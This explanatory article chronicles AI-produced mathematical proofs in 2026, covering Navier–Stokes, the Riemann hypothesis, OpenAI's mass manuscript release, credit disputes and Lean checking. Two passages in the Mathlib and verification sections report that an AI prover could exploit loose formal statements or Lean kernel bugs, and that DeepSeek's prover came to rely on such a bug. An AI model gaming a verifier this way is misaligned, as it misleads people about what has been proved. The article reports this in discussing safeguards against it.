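The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, ν∆u is friction, which slows a piece that is moving faster than its surroundings. The number ν is the viscosity, which is higher for honey than for water. The term −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure to low, and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. When ν is 0, there is no friction, and these become the Euler equations.

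Blow-up means the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. A simpler example is a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. After t seconds it equals 1/(1 − t), so it is 2 after half a second and 10 after 0.9 seconds, and it has no value at one second. A quantity that grows at a rate equal to itself also becomes huge, but it is finite at every moment.

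Limited energy doesn't by itself prevent a fluid from doing this. Suppose that a swirl passes its motion on to one half as wide and twice as fast. The new swirl has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it needs only half the energy. It also turns in a quarter of the time. If this repeated forever, all the steps together would take 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3 times as long as the first one, and by then the speed would have passed every limit. Friction becomes eight times stronger at each step, but so does the acceleration, so friction doesn't necessarily stop the process. This doesn't prove that a fluid can behave this way, but it shows why simple arguments from energy and friction can't rule it out.

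Real fluids consist of molecules and never move infinitely fast, so a blow-up means that the equations fail to describe the fluid. It has no immediate practical consequences.

### The official wording

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*. It requires a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
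|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | Unlimited | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no smooth flow continues forever |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Any smooth force | For some starting flow and force, no smooth flow continues forever |

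"Smooth" means that the flow and all its derivatives have no jumps or corners. Fefferman also required the force to fade quickly over time. He offered four statements to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinks and stretches into a thin strand as it speeds up. Its energy stays finite throughout.

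Allowing a force doesn't make the problem trivial. We can put any flow that blows up into the equation and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will normally become infinite too, which the rules forbid. OpenAI's system had to find a flow in which the enormous terms for acceleration, pressure and friction cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

The official statement of the Clay problem includes the force, and under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, in effect since 2018, a solution in either direction counts and is judged against the official description. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that most experts leave the force out when they write down the problem, and that some might therefore say the proof only relied on a loophole. That objection is wrong as a claim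 about the Clay problem. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was thrilled the problem was solved.

The experts who preferred the version without a force still had a real question. A and C could both be true, so a proof of C doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without a force. Asking for a proof either way is reasonable, and it would be moving the goalposts only if somebody used it to deny that OpenAI had solved the problem as set.

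### The human idea behind the forced proof

Fefferman ends his description by saying that standard methods seem inadequate and that the solution probably needs deep, new ideas. The main new idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who built solutions out of infinitely many layers. Tao explains that each step adds a small, finely rippled correction to the existing flow. The larger, slower part of the flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, until they dominate just in time for the next step. The ripples barely affect the larger flow, which makes the process much easier to control.

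By 2023 this method had produced a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but with a rough force. The force for each layer was smooth, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Suppose each wave in a sum is half as high as the one before and has ripples four times as fine. The heights add up to a finite total, but each wave is twice as steep as the last, and the sum has no definite slope anywhere. To keep the total force smooth, the layers' forces have to weaken much faster than their ripples get finer.

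Two groups used AI to overcome this difficulty. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, did so for the Euler equations in August. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, wrote that their work built on that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI then did so for Navier–Stokes. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. So he was right that the problem needed new ideas, but people had supplied an important one before the models finished the proof.

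### How OpenAI's agents worked

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It ran groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems, with separate groups for statements A to D of the Navier–Stokes problem. It also gave agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, which surprised the company. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.

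The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, over 4,000 times as many as Claude's two sessions on the zeta function. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

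The effort was less autonomous than the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which a model produced in a single attempt. People decided which problem should get more agents, switched to a newer version of the model partway through, and had Codex collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. OpenAI says these later prompts drew on the agents' own results. If so, the system produced the core mathematics, and the proof would still earn an A on Google DeepMind's scale.

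### The credit dispute

Alpöge and Buckmaster published their forced Euler result shortly before midnight on 7 September, hours before OpenAI's announcement, although they did not consider the papers ready. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. In a statement the same night, Buckmaster said rumours about their work had reached OpenAI. He alleged OpenAI had then concentrated on the outside force, the often-ignored part of the problem that he and Alpöge were using.

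He also asked Bubeck whether OpenAI's model had seen the pair's work in Codex. In his account in Scientific American, he says Bubeck told him the model had no access to their prompts but would not say whether its training included users' data. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on its Navier–Stokes result, and that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

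Bubeck denied that OpenAI had prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that it only later learned who the rumour was about. It acknowledges that the pair got the forced Euler result first and says it offered them a joint announcement. At first it wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

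The proofs provide some evidence for each side. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck's statement that OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem with a completely different method from the pair's, but also reports that the model's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. That similarity doesn't show copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the approach and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Without access to OpenAI's training data, outsiders can't determine whether the pair's drafts contributed.

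The rumour helped OpenAI in any case. Researchers usually don't know whether a famous problem is within reach, but OpenAI believed that somebody had just solved this one, which gave it a reason to spend millions of dollars. Alpöge and Buckmaster had in fact solved only a related problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a wider problem of trust, since researchers may no longer feel safe using AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

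Such fears also encourage people to publish before they can explain a proof. Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* that mathematicians now use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Buckmaster held back another result because its Lean check had not finished.

### The unforced proof of 20 November

Ten weeks later, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work.

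That route starts with a computer calculation of a flow that almost satisfies the equations and is "discretely self-similar", meaning it keeps returning to the same shape at a smaller size and a higher speed, like the swirls described above. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. We can show in a similar way that 2 has a square root close to 1.414. The square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more, so an exact root must lie between them.

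| Published | By | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

All the results by Alpöge and his co-authors in this table have Lean versions, as does OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The November Navier–Stokes proof removes the loophole objection. Fefferman notes that if an unforced flow can blow up, statements A and B can't both be true. Of the two November papers, Tao describes the Euler paper as human-readable but says the Navier–Stokes paper still needs work before it is a proper, professionally written proof.

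### When Clay could pay

None of these proofs can win the prize soon. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a solution must appear in a suitable publication, normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute, and at least two years must then pass. Even if a journal had printed OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028.

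The solution must also win general acceptance among mathematicians, so a Lean check alone is not enough. To judge this, the institute may look at how many articles, conferences and awards have dealt with the solution. A committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, then examines it.

OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, but the institute doesn't accept submissions, because it expects to notice any plausible solution itself. The institute also promises to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include the people who had them in the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could therefore receive a share.

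### What OpenAI released on 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds more results from an unreleased model. News reports gave different totals, partly because they counted different things. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI had grouped related manuscripts into families; *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), for example, lists 73 papers in the 40 families on theoretical computer science. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, so later reports counted 719. By 19 October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) put the number of results at 377, which barely changes any of the rates.

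*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compiles most of the other figures. The approximate numbers in the second and third rows come from applying its percentages to 372.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems fully solved, by OpenAI's account | 63% of 372, or about 234 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | 27% of 372, or about 100 |
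| Problems settled by a counterexample | 78 of 372, or 21% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired by 10 October | 14 |
| Main results checked in Lean | 300, against 719 manuscripts, or 42% |
| Average computing per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

The problems come from most areas of mathematics. One result is about colouring every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The model proved that five colours are not enough. A pattern of hexagons shows that seven are enough, so the minimum is six or seven.

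A full solution can still be a tiny improvement. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) a new method for Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves of different frequencies. Its running time for n data points grows like n(log n)^0.9999999999999, compared with n log n for the standard method. Even if everything else were equal, this would save less than one part in a trillion on a million data points. Aaronson doesn't expect anybody to use the method soon, but it answers the theoretical question of whether n log n is the limit.

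### Errors and Lean proofs

All three withdrawals resulted from a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript, because the other two depended on that manuscript's construction. Other papers in the release also depend on results from elsewhere in it. One proves that no computer program can decide, for every equation like y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, this 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. A mistake in either could invalidate the proof.

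The 17 withdrawals and repairs amount to about 2.4% of the manuscripts. This figure can only rise, because it covers the first four days and experts had not yet read most of the papers. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

The 42% figure for Lean proofs compares main results with manuscripts, so it is not the share of the 372 problems that Lean has settled. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That check matters because an answer can be correct for a misread question, as 50 of Aletheia's were.

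### The success rate and selection

If we count every family as a success, the model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. Counting only the problems that OpenAI describes as fully solved gives 5.9%. Both figures could fall as people find errors.

We can calculate these rates because OpenAI published the number of attempts, which it had not done in August. The rates apply only to this list of problems, not to open problems in general. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported 45%. The company's models are unlikely to have become so much worse, so the two lists, or the standards for counting a success, were probably very different. For the same reason, we can't directly compare 9.3% with the 3% that GPT-6 Astra scored on Adamczewski and Bloom's Erdős problems.

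Selection also affects the estimated cost per result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. But the model attempted nearly 11 problems for every one on which OpenAI published a result. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the total works out to about 32 hours per result, or about 51 per full solution.

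### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. It said most of the results came from the same procedure, but did not explain the procedure in enough detail for anyone else to repeat the work. The model remained unavailable, which TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports as a further complaint.

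The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote the next day that such a report would never pass peer review. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he asked how the system was built and trained, and whether it wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. These are fair questions, and without answers nobody can say how much came from the model and how much from the procedure around it. The total of 4,000 gives a rough failure rate, so Marcus went too far in writing that we know nothing about it, but the total doesn't show which kinds of problem the model failed on.

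None of this makes the proofs less valid, but it limits what we can conclude about the model's autonomy and about whether other people could get similar results.

### No zeros above 7/8

The most important result is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The model proved that no zero in the critical strip has a real part above 7/8, while the full hypothesis says that every zero there is on the critical line. The zeros are symmetrical about that line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Earlier proofs had ruled them out only in a thin region at each edge, which narrowed with height.

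Claude's August theorem was about the share of zeros on the line, and the others could still be almost anywhere in the strip. OpenAI's theorem sets a boundary that no zero can cross, though it gives no information about that share.

The boundary limits the error in the predicted number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). If x is 10⁸⁰, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below it, and the error is at most about 10⁷⁰. The Riemann hypothesis would reduce this limit to about 10⁴⁰. Earlier limits were much weaker because, as a fraction of x, they shrank more slowly than any fixed negative power of x.

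The proof also covers a family of related functions that mathematicians use to count primes that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number, such as those ending in 7. It is 199 pages long and has a Lean version. The formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to misstate the theorem. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

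### New ideas or new combinations

Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that this was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker result. Alex Kontorovich told the *New York Times*, in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), that one of the proofs released that day would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". A result of that kind would rate a 4 for significance on the Google DeepMind scale.

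Mathematicians had long expected any such proof to need new concepts, but experts who examined this one found none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. They say it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers left after removing multiples of certain primes. The proof therefore has new parts, though they are built mostly from familiar material.

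Roman Sauer found something similar elsewhere in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a favourite trick that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. The model used this trick, and two papers that applied it, in its solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative.

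Thomas Wolf and RAND asked for new concepts in 2025, so critics who still ask for them have not changed their criterion, and the October proof doesn't meet it. But people often said new concepts mattered because the hardest problems could not be solved without them, and the proof showed that this was false for this problem. Deep Blue similarly undermined the theory that a chess champion needs general intelligence. The remaining critics can say that models haven't been shown to invent concepts, but they now have less basis for predicting which problems will stay out of reach.

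### Late October

On 26 October OpenAI released two more results. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n statements that can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The solver must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which doubles with each added statement.

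Better methods existed, but the hypothesis was that the time must grow exponentially, multiplying by at least some fixed factor above 1 for each additional statement. For example, a method whose time grew like 2^√n, where n is the number of statements, would refute it. With 100 statements, that method would take about a thousand steps rather than 10³⁰. The new algorithm's time grows more slowly than exponentially, but this doesn't settle P versus NP, the question of whether the time can grow as slowly as a fixed power of n.

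Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in many proofs that other problems are hard, and those proofs no longer show that the problems are hard. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow reports that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says that an internal Claude model found the main algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

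The other result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's model produced a proof for the pure form of the theory, which leaves out matter, and a computer checked it.

This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November. The Clay rules accept only a complete solution to the problem as officially described, which is why a forced Navier–Stokes proof counts and this one does not yet.

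In November a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They also said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

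## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He and Buckmaster released their unforced Navier–Stokes proof the same day. OpenAI's October theorem had shown that a quarter of the critical strip contains no zeros of the zeta function. The new proof shows that every zero in the strip lies on the critical line. Both results also cover the related functions known as Dirichlet L-functions.

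*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis is true. All of them now hold unconditionally. In October, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had shown that many results in computer science relied on a false assumption.

### Stepanov's argument and the missing multiplicity

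Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, and Scientific American wrote then that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The successful attempt took about six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the note in which Alpöge announced the proof. The note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI released its 722 papers, to 16 November. Alpöge recognised in one of OpenAI's proofs an argument that Sergei Stepanov had published in 1969, but the proof lacked the part that gives the argument most of its strength.

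Stepanov was working on a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, in which a finite number system replaces the whole numbers. Suppose we use only the numbers 0 to 4 and replace every result by its remainder after division by 5. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 then has eight solutions. For x = 0, 2 and 3, the right side is 1, so y is 1 or 4. For x = 4, it is 4, so y is 2 or 3. For x = 1, it is 3, which is not a square in this system. In a system of q numbers, an equation like this has about q solutions, and the simpler hypothesis is that the number of solutions differs from q by at most a small multiple of √q. In this example, the difference is 3. The Riemann hypothesis likewise limits the error in the predicted number of primes below N to roughly √N.

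To prove such a limit, Stepanov built a formula that has a repeated zero at every solution of the equation. The number of repetitions is called the multiplicity, so (x − 1)² has a zero of multiplicity 2 at x = 1. A formula's size limits its total number of zeros, counting repetitions, so the higher the multiplicity at each solution, the fewer solutions there can be.

Suppose the formula has a zero of multiplicity M at every solution and at most (M + 3)q zeros in total, counted with multiplicity. Then there are at most (M + 3)q/M = q + 3q/M solutions. If q is about 10,000 and M is 1, the limit is 40,000, which is useless because each x has at most two matching values of y, so there can't be more than 20,000 solutions. If M is 100, the limit is 10,300. In Stepanov's argument M can be about √q, which makes the error term 3q/M about 3√q.

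Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers. We can detect it in a formula with derivatives, since (x − 1)² and its derivative, 2(x − 1), are both zero at x = 1. A whole number has no derivative, and Alpöge compares the difficulty to that of "differentiating whole numbers".

### The chain of theta lifts

Alpöge and Claude found a substitute for multiplicity in theta functions. The simplest one, for a positive number t, is

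θ(t) = 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + ...

where the numbers multiplying πt are the squares. It has a hidden symmetry, which is that θ(1/t) is always √t times θ(t). At t = 4 the function is about 1.000007, and at t = 1/4 it is about 2.000014, twice as much. Riemann used this symmetry in 1859 to relate the zeta function on one side of the critical line to its values on the other.

A theta lift uses a function of this kind to turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different variables. In the proof, each lift takes the place of one unit of multiplicity, and the output of one lift becomes the input of the next. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

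Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length √q, despite knowing Stepanov's argument well. The choice looks natural in hindsight, because √q is also the multiplicity that argument needs.

According to the note, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the right version of that setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the theory used in the later steps, and that he was partly paraphrasing Claude's summaries for those parts.

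On Google DeepMind's scale, the proof rates a C (collaboration) for autonomy and surely a 4 for significance. The autonomy grade depends on Alpöge's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he claims a substantial part of the work for himself, which he would have no reason to do if he only wanted to advertise the model. The unit distance disproof remains the clearer case of a model working alone.

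Terence Tao said in a March interview that mathematicians prized such problems because they expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge's description sounds like a new connection. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say how much its ideas will help elsewhere.

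### The statement in Mathlib

Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. The Lean code would have been weak evidence of a proof if he and Claude had also written the formal statement of the hypothesis, because a small error in that statement can make it easy to prove.

Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they defined the zeta function there and stated the hypothesis that all its zeros, apart from the well-understood negative ones, have real part 1/2.

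Loeffler and Stoll's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean risked being false because of the value it gave the zeta function at 1. The zeta function has no value there, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean fills such gaps with arbitrary values, as when it sets 1/0 to 0. Nobody had chosen the value at 1, which followed from earlier conventions. If it had happened to be 0, 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Loeffler and Stoll did a delicate calculation and found that the value is about −0.98. They warned that an AI system might one day exploit an oversight like this, and that people would then believe it had settled a conjecture when it had proved something much easier.

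By November 2026 their paper was 20 months old, and number theorists had examined the statement closely, so the criterion was fixed well before the proof. Alpöge could not have loosened it unnoticed, because thousands of people have their own copies of Mathlib. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used by the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. A critic could not have tightened the criterion after the proof appeared, either. The Riemann hypothesis left no choice of what to prove, whereas the Navier–Stokes problem had four permitted answers, and people argued over whether OpenAI had picked the right one.

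### Checking 17 million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, set out tests that an AI-written proof should pass to count as "checked in Lean". It noted that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's October release.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, kept a detailed record of one set of checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started from the archive that Alpöge had published, which contains 175,187 files and five main theorems. After a scan of the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, there were four steps:

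1. Lean compiled all 175,187 files without an error, which includes a first check by its kernel.
2. Lean listed the axioms behind the five theorems. It found only the three standard ones, so no gap or extra assumption lay anywhere beneath them.
3. The kernel checked the stored proofs from every file again. This matters because compiling a file also runs code that its author wrote, and such code could in principle interfere with the first check. The kernel accepted all 175,187.
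4. A second kernel, nanoda, which other people had written independently, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five main theorems depend on. It found no errors.

Rubinstein had finished by 21 November. Sutherland, at MIT, had got the same results on the day of the announcement, when nanoda took less than 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, stated "full confidence" in the proof. It reports that dozens of people had compiled the files, that two separate tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement, and that the proof passed all four of Xena's tests.

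A few months earlier this would have been less reassuring. After the kernel bug that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, people found more faults in August. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents had become very good at finding them. Lean's developers responded with a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory contains none. A second kernel, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, which guards against faults in the software that runs con-leche. Both kernels accepted Alpöge's proof.

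Claude wrote con-leche under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland used Claude to run their checks. The checks don't depend on trusting Claude, however, because Rubinstein published the scripts and other people wrote several of the kernels. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless asked to. The checks were still a sensible precaution, because DeepSeek's prover had come to rely on one of those bugs in 2025. For the Riemann proof to be wrong now, several different programs would all have to contain faults that the proof happened to exploit.

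### A shorter proof and the readable accounts

Alpöge guessed that people would soon simplify the argument. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, compared with 17 million in the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. Rubinstein reports that the compact edition passed every check by 26 November, including a five-hour run through six kernels. Most of the original's lines were therefore unnecessary, and its length is a poor measure of how hard the theorem is.

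A readable account of the proof is taking longer. Claude's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. TechSpot reports that he plans to write a proper paper once he can simplify the argument.

Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function and tries to use the language of classical number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, which it leaves unproved. A reader of the 22 November version could therefore follow the outline and see which pieces were missing, but would have to trust Lean for those pieces.

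Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof. Even if the theorem is true, a proof that nobody has read in full may not achieve what mathematicians want from one.

### Masullo's manuscript

Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may also have been close to a proof. He had shared a draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it a few hours after Alpöge's announcement. Williams says the draft is 900 pages long, while Mowshowitz says 940. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems.

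Long proofs of the hypothesis with known problems usually fail, so it would be unwise to count on this one. If Masullo can repair it, the proof will show that an unaided human could solve the problem. That wouldn't diminish what Alpöge and Claude did, since the two arguments are different, but it would give mathematicians a rare chance to compare how a person and a model approached the same problem.

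### VP ≠ VNP and a case of Cohen–Lenstra

Within two weeks, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both proofs have Lean versions.

The result concerns two ways to combine the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. If the rows are 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 4 − 6 = −2 and the permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. Larger grids involve many more products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20-by-20 grid. The permanent adds all of them, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

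The minus signs make the determinant much easier to calculate. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another never changes it. If we subtract three times the first row from the second, the rows become 1, 2 and 0, −2. The determinant is still −2, but the permanent changes from 10 to −2. We can repeat this to fill one corner of a large grid with zeros until only one product is left, which takes a few thousand multiplications for 20 rows. The new theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

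In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", which ranks it above October's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. P versus NP remains open.

On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some number systems, a number can factorise in more than one way. If we allow √−5, for instance, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A system's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each possible class group occurs. In one family of systems, it predicts that the group's size is a multiple of 3 about 44% of the time.

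Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. Like the Riemann proof, this was a collaboration, but it shows that a third company's models could produce research of this kind.

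### What forecasters had expected

Few people had thought any of this likely in 2026. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked 2,778 AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do them within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task. Their combined estimates gave 33 of the tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The few they expected to take longer included proving publishable theorems and solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem.

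The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and 60 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier contests, when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81%, and the least confident quarter at about 30%. The panel's median forecasts for 2030 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, who was more optimistic than most.

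Public forecasting sites asked similar questions. A market on Manifold, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, stood at 31% in July 2025. Metaculus's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) required that an AI system work independently and that a journal publish its proof. Metaculus had a separate forecast for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
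|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Even chance of publishable theorems by AI only after 2033 | Unit distance disproof, May 2026 |
| October 2023 | The same researchers | Even chance of solving a problem such as a Millennium problem only after 2033 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
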